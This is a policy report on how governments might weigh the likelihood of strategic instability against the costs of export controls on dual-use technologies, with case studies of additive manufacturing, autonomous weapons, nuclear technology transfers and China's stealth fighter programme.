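# Deciding Which Dual-Use Technologies to Restrict: The Likelihood of Instability Against the Cost of Control

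## The decision and the terms it uses

Many technologies have both civilian and military uses. Governments restrict the transfer of some of them abroad because they fear that a rival state or a dangerous group will use them to gain military power. Officials often have to decide whether to restrict something ordinary, such as an industrial 3D printer that builds large metal parts. Aircraft makers and machine shops in a dozen countries might want to buy the printer, but it could also make parts for missiles or for the centrifuges that enrich uranium, so someone in the defence ministry proposes requiring a licence to export it.

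As soon as a licence rule takes effect, the manufacturer loses sales, and honest buyers wait for paperwork or turn to a foreign competitor. The benefit is much less certain. The rival may never have wanted the printer, may fail to make anything useful with it, or may find an equally good one elsewhere. But if the government does nothing and the fear turns out to be right, it cannot recover the machines it let the manufacturer sell.

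In *Double or Nothing*, a working paper for the University of Maryland, the political scientist Alexander Montgomery (2020) writes that policymakers must "carefully weigh the likelihood of instability against the cost of preventing diffusion." Most of the paper explains why instability is often less likely than it looks. However, Montgomery does not quantify the likelihood or the cost, or give a procedure for comparing them.

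### The terms

In this report, a dual-use technology is one with both civilian and military uses. One example, from Robert Rosner's preface to *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, is the chemistry of Chinese fireworks, which by the tenth century had also produced fire arrows for battle. Harris (2016), in the same volume, compared several definitions of the term. European and American export rules define it by the item's uses, as this report does. That suits export rules because they have to name goods; intention is considered later, when a licensing officer asks who the buyer is. The US National Academy of Sciences, writing about biology in 2004, focused instead on the user, and was concerned about legitimate technologies in the hands of bioterrorists. Researchers at the University of Maryland used a broader definition that included research that might do harm by accident.

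An enabling technology, which economists call a general-purpose technology, is one that many sectors use and that speeds up further innovation. Examples include the steam engine and semiconductors. Montgomery worries about these more than about any single weapon, because a recipient who masters one also gets better at inventing new technologies. His candidates in 2020 were 3D printing, artificial intelligence, and the technologies behind advanced sensing and communication. They are difficult to restrict because large civilian demand and falling prices help them spread, and because a restriction also affects many harmless customers.

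Diffusion is the spread of an invention to new holders. Montgomery sorts the routes into buying, begging, stealing and copying. In an example of buying, A. Q. Khan, who ran a black market in Pakistani centrifuge technology, ordered casings for Libya from a factory in Malaysia. Begging means getting direct assistance, as when France sent engineers to help Israel with its plutonium programme. According to one open-source account, China stole data on the American F-35 fighter through computer networks. Copying can require very little information. After the United States flew its F-117 stealth aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, Russia and China knew that stealth worked, and both invested heavily in it.

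Adoption is the recipient's success in producing the invention or putting it to regular use. Libya received centrifuge parts from Pakistan but, according to Montgomery, did little more than uncrate them. North Korea also imported centrifuge technology, but learned to design and build the machines itself. The technology diffused to both countries, but only North Korea adopted it.

Transformation is a change in how armed forces equip, organise and operate that alters what they can do. An army can adopt a technology without transforming, as when it fits a new radio into its old vehicles. South Africa built nuclear weapons but never integrated them into its military in any significant way. The US Army's Force XXI programme, by contrast, digitised and decentralised command, which allowed units in Iraq to fight more aggressively while dispersed.

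The last term, strategic stability, is the hardest to define. It is a condition in which no party sees an incentive to strike first, or to change its forces for fear that another will. Two nuclear powers are stable if each could absorb an attack and still deliver a devastating retaliation. A missile defence good enough to stop the retaliation would undermine that stability, and this reasoning lay behind the 1972 treaty limiting such defences. The idea owes most to the economist Thomas Schelling, but strategists have never agreed on one definition, as the essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* recounts. The United States did not always put stability first, because it also wanted to use nuclear threats to protect places such as West Berlin.

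That history matters to an official because "this technology is destabilising" can be a polite way of saying "we would lose our lead". Both can be true. Montgomery treats a rapid closing of the gap with American forces as a danger in itself, because sudden shifts in the balance of forces make war more likely. He also allows that a rival may increase stability if it uses the same technology for defence or deterrence. A proposal to restrict a technology should therefore state whether it is meant to prevent a loss of stability or the loss of a lead.

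### From invention to instability

Montgomery draws the process as two parallel tracks. On one, the United States and its allies invent something, adopt it and perhaps transform their forces with it. On the other, a competitor acquires the invention by one of the four routes, then has to adopt it and transform its own forces before the balance changes. The tracks meet only at the end, where they jointly affect stability.

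A competitor acquires an invention, or more often a piece of one, such as a device or a set of blueprints. It does not acquire the working system around the invention, including the trained people and their habits. Because the inventor's forces keep changing in the meantime, the comparison should be between the competitor's forces when they have finished adopting the invention and the inventor's forces at that same date.

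Diffusion, adoption, transformation and a harmful effect on stability must all occur, which lowers the odds faster than intuition suggests. If, for illustration, each had an even chance given the steps before it, the chance of all four would be one in sixteen.

Nuclear history gives some idea of how often states receive weapons-related technology but do not build weapons. Montgomery uses a dataset by the political scientist Matthew Kroenig, who counted at least fourteen transfers of uranium enrichment or plutonium reprocessing technology between 1958 and 2002. Of the twelve recipients, China, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea built weapons. Libya, Iraq and Egypt never properly adopted the technology. Algeria, Iran, Japan, Brazil and Taiwan adopted it but did not develop a successful weapons programme. Five other states, including France and India, built weapons without any such transfer.

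The tally supports Montgomery's claim that diffusion often comes to nothing, though four out of twelve is not a reassuring rate when the outcome is a nuclear arsenal. Japan's place in the tally also probably reflects Japan's intentions more than its ability, and an enrichment plant is much harder to absorb than a software file.

Even the successes may owe less to the transfer than they seem to. China had planned to use plutonium in its first bomb and switched to enriched uranium after Soviet help. Montgomery reports that without this help, China could have tested a plutonium bomb around the time it tested the uranium one. So the harm to count is the difference between what happens with the transfer and what would have happened without it.

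Montgomery gives two reasons why many technologies that spread will not be threats. First, a technology may not lead to a transformation, because the recipient lacks the money, skills or organisation to use it, or because its generals do not want to change. Second, a competitor may need years to get a copied technology working, and by then the inventor has already improved on it.

The second reason is sound for capabilities whose value depends on being better than an opponent's, such as fighter aircraft, where the inferior plane can be shot down. It is weaker for capabilities that do harm regardless of what anyone else has. North Korea took 20 to 25 years to develop nuclear weapons under export controls aimed at it. The delay was worthwhile, but the weapons were still dangerous despite their old design.

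Montgomery's later essay, *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, adds a stage to the chain that he calls stabilization, meaning other states' efforts to contain or reverse the spread. With that stage included, he expects new technologies to have a small net effect on nuclear proliferation. His main example is Khan's network. Khan had stolen plans for a centrifuge that its European developer had already abandoned, and the Pakistani version took about six years to complete, compared with an average of two for simpler designs that other countries developed on their own. Khan's customers all relied on the same parts, which American and British intelligence learned to track, and a shipment was intercepted in 2003. Montgomery concludes that the spread of centrifuges ended up slowing proliferation, although he grants that it has probably enlarged North Korea's stockpile.

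The forecast of a small net effect depends partly on countermeasures being taken, so a government would misuse it by citing it as a reason to do nothing.

Montgomery still considers preventive measures prudent, and he holds that most opportunities to preserve stability come before a technology has diffused. Afterwards, the remaining obstacles mostly depend on the technology or the recipient, and outsiders can only try to influence motives through norms, confidence-building and arms control. He recommends licences for specialised 3D printers that can make large, complex components, which is nearly the same as the proposal the imaginary official is considering. He also recommends better cyber security, closer checks on what legal buyers do with their purchases, and security features built into products from the start.

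However, he asks of any restriction whether the buyer could get the item from another seller or steal it, whether the control would draw attention to the item's value, and whether continued sales would bring benefits such as a dependent customer or a chance to monitor the programme.

The case for early action is that a restriction works best before the technology has spread, but that is also when an official knows least about who will want it and what they could do with it. An official who waits for better evidence risks acting after the technology has spread, when a restriction is less effective.

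### Export controls and the supplier groups

Governments usually restrict dual-use technologies through export controls, which are laws that require permission to transfer listed goods, software or knowledge to foreign persons or places. The government publishes the list, and a firm that wants to sell a listed item abroad must apply for a licence. Officials consider the item, the buyer and the stated use before they approve or refuse the application. Emailing design files can also count as an export, but customs officers are far more likely to stop a physical shipment.

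One government's refusal to sell achieves little if another supplier agrees to, so supplier states coordinate their control lists through four groups. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (2026) dates from 1975, the year after India's first nuclear test, and has 48 participating governments. It keeps one list of items made especially for nuclear use and another of dual-use items. The Australia Group covers chemical and biological weapons. It began in 1985 in response to Iraq's use of chemical weapons, according to *Multilateral Export Control Regimes*, a summary by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). The Australia Group (2026) now lists 42 countries and the European Union as participants. The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), founded in 1987, has 35 member countries and focuses on rockets and drones that can carry 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. The Wassenaar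 Arrangement has the broadest scope, covering conventional arms and dual-use goods generally. It replaced CoCom, the Western allies' Cold War export committee, in 1996 and now has 42 members.

None of these groups issues licences. The nuclear suppliers' guidelines are not legally binding and each government decides its own cases, as the group explains in *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), an International Atomic Energy Agency circular. The MTCR likewise describes itself as an informal political understanding. Group decisions take effect only when members write them into national or European law. In September 2026 the European Commission updated the EU's list to match decisions that three of the groups had taken in 2025, adding chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls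 on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026).

Wassenaar members also remove items from the lists. In December 2025 they dropped certain temperature sensors and underwater lights that they judged to have no remaining military significance (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025). Adding or removing an item requires consensus, and Russia is a member. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) notes accusations that Russia has blocked attempts to update the lists.

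### The order of the questions

An official can take the judgement in an order that allows for stopping early:

1. Name the instability. Who would gain what capability, and why would that tempt anyone to strike first or to rearm?
2. Estimate whether the recipient could turn the technology into military power.
3. Estimate how long that would take, and what an extra year or two of delay would be worth.
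4. Ask whether a restriction would produce that delay, and in what form.
5. Count what the restriction costs, including the costs that fall on allies and on the restricting country's own industry.
6. Weigh the likelihood of harm against that cost.

A technology that fails at the first or second step needs no cost estimate. Two current disputes require all six steps: the sale of advanced AI chips and access to frontier AI models, meaning the most capable ones.

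## Narrowing the list to technologies that could cause instability

Governments often list the wrong technologies as sensitive. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, when Japan seemed about to overtake the United States in high technology, American agencies, academics and industry associations published dozens of lists of critical technologies. Ding and Dafoe (2021), in *The Logic of Strategic Assets*, reviewed these lists and found that they included some technologies that did not belong and omitted others that did.

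A 1986 Commerce Department report put the country's trade deficit in high technology at $2.6 billion, which led to new councils and commissions. But the department had classified whole industries, so it counted scales and cash registers as high technology because they came under "Office and Computing Machines". When analysts counted products instead, the balance for 1985 to 1988 changed from a deficit of $17 billion to a surplus of $3.5 billion.

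Military planners had overlooked rayon. In November 1988 an apparel company called Avtex announced that it was closing. It was the only producer of the rayon fibre that American missiles and rockets needed, and the military's supply would have run out before it could certify other sources. Officials and aerospace firms eventually negotiated a deal to keep Avtex open.

### A test for strategic assets

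Ding and Dafoe's remedy is a test that multiplies three factors:

strategic level = importance × externality × rivalry

Importance means economic or military usefulness. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the decision-maker, so a private firm or a single branch of the armed forces will give it too little weight. Rivalry, which Ding and Dafoe call "nationalization", is how much the effect favours one nation over its competitors.

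Because the factors multiply, an asset that scores zero on any of them is not strategic. The M240 machine gun is essential to an infantry platoon, but most countries can easily build or buy one, so it needs no attention from the top of government. A new brewing technique might be hard for latecomers to copy, but it would not change any country's power. Basic medical research is important and firms underinvest in it, but its benefits spread to rivals as well.

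Ding and Dafoe describe three logics by which an externality can make an asset strategic. In the cumulative logic, early leaders build up advantages that newcomers struggle to match. Aircraft engines, for example, cost so much to develop and take so long to learn to make that Chinese firms still trailed the leading producers in 2021 despite state support. The infrastructure logic applies to technologies that improve a whole economy or military. In the late nineteenth century, American railroads produced large gains for manufacturers and food wholesalers that the railroad companies could not collect. The dependency logic applies to supplies that have few substitutes and that an adversary could cut off. Around the start of the First World War, Chile produced almost 80 per cent of the world's nitrates, which Germany needed for explosives, and the British blockade stopped the shipments.

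An official considering an export restriction has to look at these logics from the supplier's side. A rival's dependency gives the supplier leverage, and if the supplier has a cumulative advantage, a rival who cannot buy the item will also struggle to make it. An infrastructure technology is usually also an enabling technology, and it is just as difficult to restrict.

The test works only on specific items, not on whole categories such as "machine tools" or "biotechnology". In 1986 the US government treated the entire machine-tool industry as strategic and persuaded Japan and other countries to limit their exports to the United States for five years. The category included standard models that many countries made, and the limits held back new suppliers in Belgium, Denmark, Italy and Spain that were reducing American dependence on Japan. Ding and Dafoe think the government should have concentrated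 on the few types that Japan dominated, such as grinders for ceramics. This case involved restricting imports, but an export list can go wrong in the same way if its entries are too broad.

Ding and Dafoe designed the test to identify what deserves a government's attention, and the right response may be a subsidy or a stockpile, so a high score does not show that a technology is dangerous. Dangerous technologies can also score low. They note that even nuclear weapons may score low on externality, because states already take full account of them. Published science scores low on rivalry because everyone can read it, and so would a paper describing how to make a dangerous pathogen. A technology that a small group could use to kill large numbers of people should therefore stay on the list whatever its score.

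### Naming the harm

The assessor should next write down how the harm would come about, in enough detail that somebody can check the claim. For example, the claim that quantum sensing could be destabilising is too vague to check until the assessor adds that quantum sensors might let country A find country B's missile submarines, which B relies on for retaliation. Most fears about dual-use technology involve one of four mechanisms: a shift in the balance of forces, an incentive to strike first, an arms race, or mass harm by a small group.

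A shift in the balance of forces is dangerous when it gives the rising side hope of winning a war or the declining side a reason to fight before it falls further behind. Montgomery thinks smaller powers are unlikely to upset overall stability this way, because they lack the power and tend to use new weapons defensively. That argument is reasonable for the balance between great powers, but it is little help in judging the risk of a regional war.

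An incentive to strike first usually arises from a threat to the other side's ability to retaliate. *Deterring or Spiralling?* (Ellison, Sweijs and Ghirotto, 2025), a report for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies, lists five ways a nuclear state can protect that ability. It can build more weapons than an enemy could destroy at once, hide them, keep them moving, harden their silos, or loosen central control over their launch. The assessor can therefore ask which of these protections the technology would defeat. Better sensors, for instance, threaten concealment and mobility, while a cyberattack on command links might block a launch order.

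If the threat is real, the state that holds the technology may conclude that a first strike would succeed. Its opponent may reach the same conclusion and decide in a crisis to use its weapons before it loses them. Ellison and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence on such decisions. They cite the American strategist Alain Enthoven, who pointed out to a general that neither of them had fought a nuclear war.

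An arms race can begin because a government believes that a rival is seeking a first-strike advantage, even if the rival's programme would never have worked. To judge whether a technology could cause an arms race, the assessor therefore has to consider what others will believe about it as well as what it can do.

Governments also restrict technologies that could help a small group cause mass harm, such as by attacking with a pathogen. This is not strategic instability in the strict sense, since it need not involve a balance between states. Governments need different evidence to assess this risk, and the size of the recipient's army, for example, is irrelevant.

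These mechanisms differ in how much they depend on who is ahead. A harm is relative if it depends on the recipient's position compared with someone else's, as with fighter aircraft, and absolute if an outdated capability can still cause it, as with nuclear weapons. For a relative harm, the assessor has to say whose forces the recipient's are being compared with. China's J-20 fighter, which Montgomery judges inferior to the American F-22 in stealth, engines and avionics, may still be a serious problem for a neighbour with older planes. An old software exploit can also cause absolute harm, because it still works on any machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

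A simple way to tell the two kinds of harm apart is to imagine that the recipient obtains today's version of the technology in ten years. If nobody would be worse off, the harm is relative, and staying ahead may be enough protection. If people would still die, a lead helps only if it produces a countermeasure. Many technologies can cause both kinds of harm; for example, a swarm of outdated drones might fail against a well-defended warship but still devastate a town.

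### Whether growing investment favours attack or defence

Technologies often become cheaper as they spread, so all sides end up with more of them. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines what happens when attacker and defender both invest more. In two of the cases it models, rising investment helps the attacker at first and the defender later.

Their cyberattack model is the simpler one. Suppose a piece of software contains N undiscovered flaws. The attacker's effort would uncover A of them and the defender's effort would uncover D, each at random, and the attacker can use only the flaws that the defender has missed. The expected number of usable flaws is then:

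min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

Suppose an attacker and a defender put equal effort into finding the ten flaws in a program. If each finds two, the attacker has on average 1.6 usable flaws. That average rises to 2.5 if each finds five, falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and reaches zero if each finds ten, because the defender has found them all.

Ground invasions follow a similar curve. The defender has to spread troops along the whole front, while the attacker can mass them at a few points. Suppose there are ten possible points of attack, each with room for at most one unit of troops, and the attacker needs more than twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. If each army has one unit, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With two units each, 1.2 units get through, but with five units each none do, because the defender is then strong enough at every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe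 suggest that the German invasion of France in 1940 might have gone worse for Germany if both sides had had twice the resources, since cost was one reason France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border.

Missile attacks on ships probably do not follow this curve. If the defender fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and interceptors succeed 80% of the time, two missiles out of ten get through, and twenty out of a hundred. Hits therefore increase as both sides add missiles. A defender could prevent this only by filling the sky with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Drones might be able to do it because they can hover, coordinate and engage several attackers in turn, but Garfinkel and Dafoe think this is far from certain.

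In the models, the same tool can help attackers when it is scarce and defenders when it is abundant, so the claim that a tool "helps attackers" is incomplete. AI tools now find software flaws far better than they did in 2019, which makes the cyber case a practical question. A weakness of the cyber model is that a flaw counts as harmless once the defender has found it. In practice, someone has to write a fix and users have to install it, so the point at which defenders benefit may come much later than the formula suggests.

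Scholars also dispute whether easier attack leads to instability. The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that states feel more threatened, and act sooner, when attacking is easier than defending. Garfinkel and Dafoe take no side but note that some scholars expect easier attack to increase stability in certain settings. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which states do worst when the attacker's advantage is intermediate, because they have to arm heavily to deter one another and the wars that do occur are large. When the advantage is very high, war is likely but tends to be short and less costly. An official should therefore treat an attacker's advantage as a reason to examine more closely how the technology could cause harm, not as proof that it is destabilising.

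### Whether others can tell civilian from military use

Distinguishability is how easily outsiders can tell whether a state is using a technology for civilian or military ends. It depends on what the equipment looks like, whether military and civilian versions need different factories, where the owner deploys the equipment, and how quickly one version could be converted into the other. When outsiders cannot tell, they have to plan for the worst, and a state that honestly intends civilian use cannot convincingly reassure them.

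Military and civilian uses of a technology can become easier to tell apart, as happened with rockets. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles and wanted to inspect Soviet launch sites, because the Soviet Union used the same boosters and facilities for space flights as for missiles. The Soviet government refused and the proposal failed. By the early 1970s the missiles sat in hardened underground silos, while space rockets had become larger and flew from well-known sites with pads above ground. The two countries could then agree on missile limits without inspections.

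By contrast, from the 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also disable it. Soviet negotiators wanted the American Space Shuttle counted as an anti-satellite weapon. Three rounds of talks on banning such weapons failed between 1978 and 1989.

If a technology has only a few uses, inspection can make up for the difficulty of telling military uses from civilian ones. A state that opens its uranium enrichment plant to inspectors reveals little about its tanks and aircraft. Inspection is harder for technologies used throughout the economy and the armed forces, as drones now are, because an inspector looking for one forbidden use will see many legitimate secrets. A technology that is widely used, and whose military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, belongs near the top of the list because neither reassurance nor arms control is likely to contain the fear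 it causes.

Asking the same questions may show that a technology's spread would improve stability. Once both superpowers had reconnaissance satellites, each could count the other's missile silos, which made limits on missiles easier to verify. A rival that learns to build quieter submarines has less reason to fire early in a crisis, because more of its weapons would survive an attack.

Ellison and colleagues observe that policymakers, especially American ones, dislike being vulnerable to retaliation and look for ways to destroy or intercept an opponent's weapons. If the only objection to a sale is that it would make a rival's deterrent harder to destroy, restricting it would protect a lead over that rival but might reduce stability.

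### Additive manufacturing

Montgomery assessed two enabling technologies in 2020, and enough time has passed to test his judgements as forecasts. He expected additive manufacturing, or 3D printing, to affect strategic stability only marginally.

3D printing is clearly important. General Electric, Aerojet Rocketdyne and the Chinese military were already printing metal parts for jet engines, rockets and fighter aircraft when he wrote. But it scores poorly on rivalry, because the United States, China, Iran, India, South Africa, Germany and Taiwan were all building up expertise. "3D printing" as a whole should therefore come off the list, though particular machines or uses might still belong on it.

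One fear was that small groups would print guns. Montgomery replied that the world already had plenty of guns, and that printed ones still needed metal parts and ammunition. He doubted that an armed group would hide in a jungle and print a cache of weapons. Resistance fighters in Myanmar did roughly that after the 2021 coup, but their printed carbines seem to have been mainly a stopgap until they could capture or buy factory-made rifles. This largely supports his view that printed guns would make little difference.

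The more serious fear was a hidden nuclear programme. Printing produces little scrap, which removes one of the traces that intelligence agencies look for. Montgomery pointed out that a building full of printed centrifuges would give off as much heat as one full of conventional centrifuges, and that orders for special powders, such as maraging steel, would be a warning. Such warnings can be wrong: an order for aluminium tubes correctly pointed to North Korea's centrifuge programme, but the tubes Iraq ordered were for rockets.

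He also thought that North Korea would gain less from printers than a newcomer would, because it already had computer-controlled machine tools. He judged that printing the core of a bomb was clearly out of reach for now, though he noted that American laboratories had already had some success with a uranium alloy powder. That judgement needs regular review more than any of his others about printing, because the harm would be absolute if it turned out to be wrong.

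The civilian and military uses of printers are hard to tell apart, but Montgomery thought printers could add to stability. A state could show that its purposes were civilian by accepting monitoring of its printers or relying on foreign suppliers. A country that visibly had the industrial skill to build a bomb but chose not to might even gain some deterrence from the skill alone.

In 2020 export rules covered some of the powders but not the machines. In September 2024 the US Commerce Department added to its control list certain advanced metal printers that monitor and adjust the printing process as it runs. This is close to what Montgomery recommended, although he would have selected machines by the size and complexity of the parts they can make.

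He did not discuss the use of 3D printing in the war in Ukraine, probably its largest military use since then. Volunteers and small firms have printed drone parts and bomb fittings in quantity, often on ordinary desktop machines. Printing mattered there because it helped make drones cheap, and no practical licensing rule could cover such printers.

### Autonomous weapons

Montgomery expected more serious effects from autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a further human decision. Drawing on work by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, he described two ways they could cause instability. First, if weapons act faster than people can deliberate, a side that hesitates may lose its forces before it decides what to do, so both sides have a reason to strike early. Second, outsiders cannot easily confirm whether a weapon is autonomous, so each side may assume that the other's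 weapons are and build its own. Autonomous weapons are a harder case than rockets or printers because the only difference between an autonomous weapon and one that is not may be its software.

He was reassured because he expected militaries to be reluctant to deploy full autonomy. He divided autonomy into four functions: mobility, navigation, targeting and the trigger. Armed forces had accepted systems that automated three of them, he wrote, but were unlikely to approve all four, because they are conservative and because even a small rate of mistaken identification could be disastrous. He added that "Computer vision and AI is still in its infancy", citing a blog post from 2012. The source was already dated in 2020 and the claim is plainly untrue in 2026, though the institutional reasons have held up better.

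Events since then have partly supported Montgomery's view. A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used drones programmed to attack without a data link to an operator, but it did not establish that the drones had killed anyone in that mode. In Ukraine both sides have used drones that can complete an attack after jamming cuts the link, but a person has usually already chosen the target, as Montgomery expected. He did not consider that jamming gives even a cautious military a strong reason to automate more of the attack. He did allow that states willing to risk accidents might move sooner.

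Montgomery's doubts about arms control have held up well. Governments met in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026 to discuss what might become the basis of an agreement on autonomous weapons, as Travers (2026) explained beforehand in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*. Halfway through, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding instrument, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. The conference did not agree a mandate to negotiate a treaty because the United States and Russia opposed it, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). Montgomery had worried that a ban would favour countries that care less about international norms, but his own country was one of the two that opposed the mandate.

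The campaigners worry mainly about a different harm than he does. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) warned that inaction would leave civilians dangerously exposed. A crude autonomous weapon could do that harm just as an advanced one could, whereas the pressure to strike early depends on how each side's weapons compare.

Autonomous weapons therefore belong on the short list, but "autonomy" is too broad to be an entry, as "machine tools" was. It combines machine learning, sensors, communications and vehicles, most of which have large civilian markets. An official would have to name a part, such as a guidance module that lets a drone pick out vehicles by itself, and a recipient who could not easily get it elsewhere. Even a perfect restriction on that part would leave some of the danger, because the restricting country's own autonomous weapons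 can also have accidents or give an opponent a reason to strike first.

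## Estimating whether a recipient could turn the technology into military power

An official who has identified a technology, a recipient and a harm still has to judge whether the recipient could use the technology. Drone guidance modules, for example, are of little use to an army that cannot make more of them, fit them to its drones or train units to use them. Recipients have failed at every stage between obtaining a technology and gaining military power from it, often for reasons an official can look for in advance.

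### What each route carries

The four routes that Montgomery describes (buying, begging, stealing and copying) give recipients different things. Buyers get devices or parts, and thieves mostly get documents and data. A government that copies something it has seen demonstrated may learn only that the thing can be done. Recipients seldom get much tacit knowledge, the know-how that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives the example of an employee with thirty years in manufacturing, who can probably tell which of two designs will be easier to make but may be unable to explain exactly why.

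Direct assistance, or "begging," transfers the most know-how because experts can come with the equipment. The Israelis struggled to replace the hundreds of French employees on their plutonium project after France withdrew most of its help. Assistance on this scale rarely happens without the supplier government's consent, so that government can stop it more easily than theft.

A buyer gains some know-how along with the technology if it also hires people or attracts foreign investment. Khan paid Swiss, British and German nationals to arrange the manufacture and shipment of centrifuge parts for Libya. China has encouraged foreign firms to invest and to take local partners, partly so that the partners can learn from them.

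Stolen plans may do little to help a country build a weapon. Soviet spies obtained partial information about the American atomic bomb, but the leaders of the Soviet project withheld it from the designers and used it mainly to check their work. Soviet scientists had to verify all of it, and Montgomery doubts that it saved them time, since their main obstacle was a shortage of uranium. Withholding the information may have helped later, because the physicists gained tacit knowledge by solving the problems themselves. Espionage transfers more knowledge when it recruits an expert. One designer of the American B-2 bomber worked remotely for China on making the exhaust of its cruise missiles harder to detect.

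Public knowledge also may not be enough for a country to copy a military technology. A Soviet physicist explained in a scientific journal in 1962 how to reduce radar reflections, but the United States still had no rival in stealth technology almost six decades later, according to The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

### Barriers to adoption

Montgomery names complexity, absorption capacity, organisational practices and sabotage as further barriers to adoption. Gilli and Gilli report that combat aircraft have become far more complex, going from hundreds of components in the 1930s to about 300,000 in the 2010s. All of these components have to work together, and small errors matter. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface are enough to spoil a stealth aircraft's concealment from radar. Mauro Gilli explained in an interview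 with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way*, that even a perfect component may corrode faster than expected because of an electrochemical reaction with the part beside it.

Inventors can have the same difficulty with their own products. The United States needed more of a material code-named Fogbank to refurbish its nuclear warheads, but it had kept few records of the production process, and most of the experienced staff had left. Making the material again took ten years and more than $90 million.

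Absorption capacity is the money, skills, industry and organisation that a recipient needs to adopt a technology. Sometimes a recipient lacks only one thing. The Walker spy ring gave the Soviet Union information on how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. Japan's Toshiba and Norway's Kongsberg then sold the Soviets better machines. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, recounts that American analysts discovered highly advanced propellers on Soviet submarines in 1987. An official who had rated Soviet absorption capacity as "low" would have missed how close the Soviets were. Listing what the recipient lacks and asking whether it could buy each item is more useful than a single rating.

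A technology may also depend on organisational practices that the recipient does not share. The F-35 fighter exchanges data with other American aircraft and with operations centres, so a country must adopt many other systems to benefit fully from it. Even the US Air Force has had trouble connecting its aircraft, since its F-22s could not send information to its F-35s.

A recipient that depends on foreign parts is vulnerable to sabotage. According to Montgomery, Western knowledge of the centrifuges that Khan supplied helped saboteurs attack Iran's uranium enrichment, most famously with the Stuxnet computer virus. Even the possibility of sabotage makes stolen or smuggled technology more expensive to use, because the recipient has to check it.

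### Battleships and stealth fighters

Gilli and Gilli argue that these barriers have become much higher since the early twentieth century. They compare Germany's attempt to match the British battleship *Dreadnought* with China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter.

*Dreadnought* entered service in 1906 and made every existing battleship obsolete. Germany had been building modern warships for little more than a decade, and its naval leaders had ignored intelligence about the new design. Yet it built comparable ships within three to five years, partly because its civilian industries could supply what the navy needed. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp was about as effective as eight inches from a British firm. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, 2.45 per cent of British shots hit, compared with 2.3 per cent of German shots.

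China had far more help. Its hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. It obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia, and Russian experts taught its workers to assemble the Su-27 fighter. It also spent about $22 billion on engine development between 2010 and 2015. But the J-20, which China began in the late 1990s and commissioned in 2017, was still inferior to the F-22 when Gilli and Gilli wrote. One of the engines intended for it had exploded in a ground test.

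Imitation seems to have saved China no time, because the J-20, like the F-22, took about twenty years. Gilli and Gilli put the saving in money at 14 to 20 per cent, although the estimates they cite, $100 million to $120 million for each J-20 and $143 million for each F-22, imply 16 to 30 per cent. They also note that the US Air Force found in 2017 that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped only six years earlier, would cost $10 billion.

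China's later progress is less reassuring for the United States. China had built only about 50 J-20s by the end of 2019, but by mid-2026 it had probably received around 500, according to an observer quoted in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?* (Newdick, 2026). The US Air Force, by comparison, has 185 F-22s. New J-20s now have Chinese engines instead of Russian ones. The Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, expects about 1,000 J-20s to be in service by 2030.

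China has clearly adopted the technology, though its aircraft may still be worse than their American counterparts. In Military Times' *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (2026), an analyst says that unreliable engines limit how often J-20s can fly. He also thinks that China's newer J-35 copies features of the F-35 without its adaptable software or the tactics to go with it.

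Gilli and Gilli were right that China could not take a shortcut, and Andrea Gilli acknowledged in the interview with Gady that some countries might catch up with time. China's case shows that a country that has not adopted a technology may still adopt it later, so any estimate of adoption needs a date. In 2019, for example, an official should have given very different odds of China having stealth fighters in quantity in 2020 and in 2026.

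### Barriers to transformation

A recipient that gets a technology working may still gain little from it if its armed forces do not adapt to use it. Montgomery sees four barriers to transformation: military resistance, the complexity of existing systems, poor governance and weak motive.

Military organisations typically resist innovation until a competitor or a threat to their budget forces them to change. Their systems are also hard to change because so many people and machines depend on one another. But soldiers sometimes adopt technology without waiting for a plan. In the 1991 Gulf War they taped civilian GPS receivers to their dashboards to navigate the desert, and in the Iraq War they used e-mail and chat rooms to keep track of battles. Resistance at the top is therefore less likely to stop a recipient from adopting a cheap technology with many uses than a new kind of warship.

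Poor governance has ruined several nuclear programmes. Regimes built around one leader seem to pursue nuclear weapons more often than others but succeed less often. Perón's Argentina and Gaddafi's Libya both fell for swindlers who promised a quick route to the bomb. China and North Korea succeeded by insulating their weapons programmes from how the rest of the state was run, so an official should look at how the particular programme is run. Corruption or turmoil in the wider military doesn't reliably predict failure either. *Latest Pentagon Report* (Erickson, 2026) describes how the Pentagon's December 2025 report on China found continued progress despite extensive purges.

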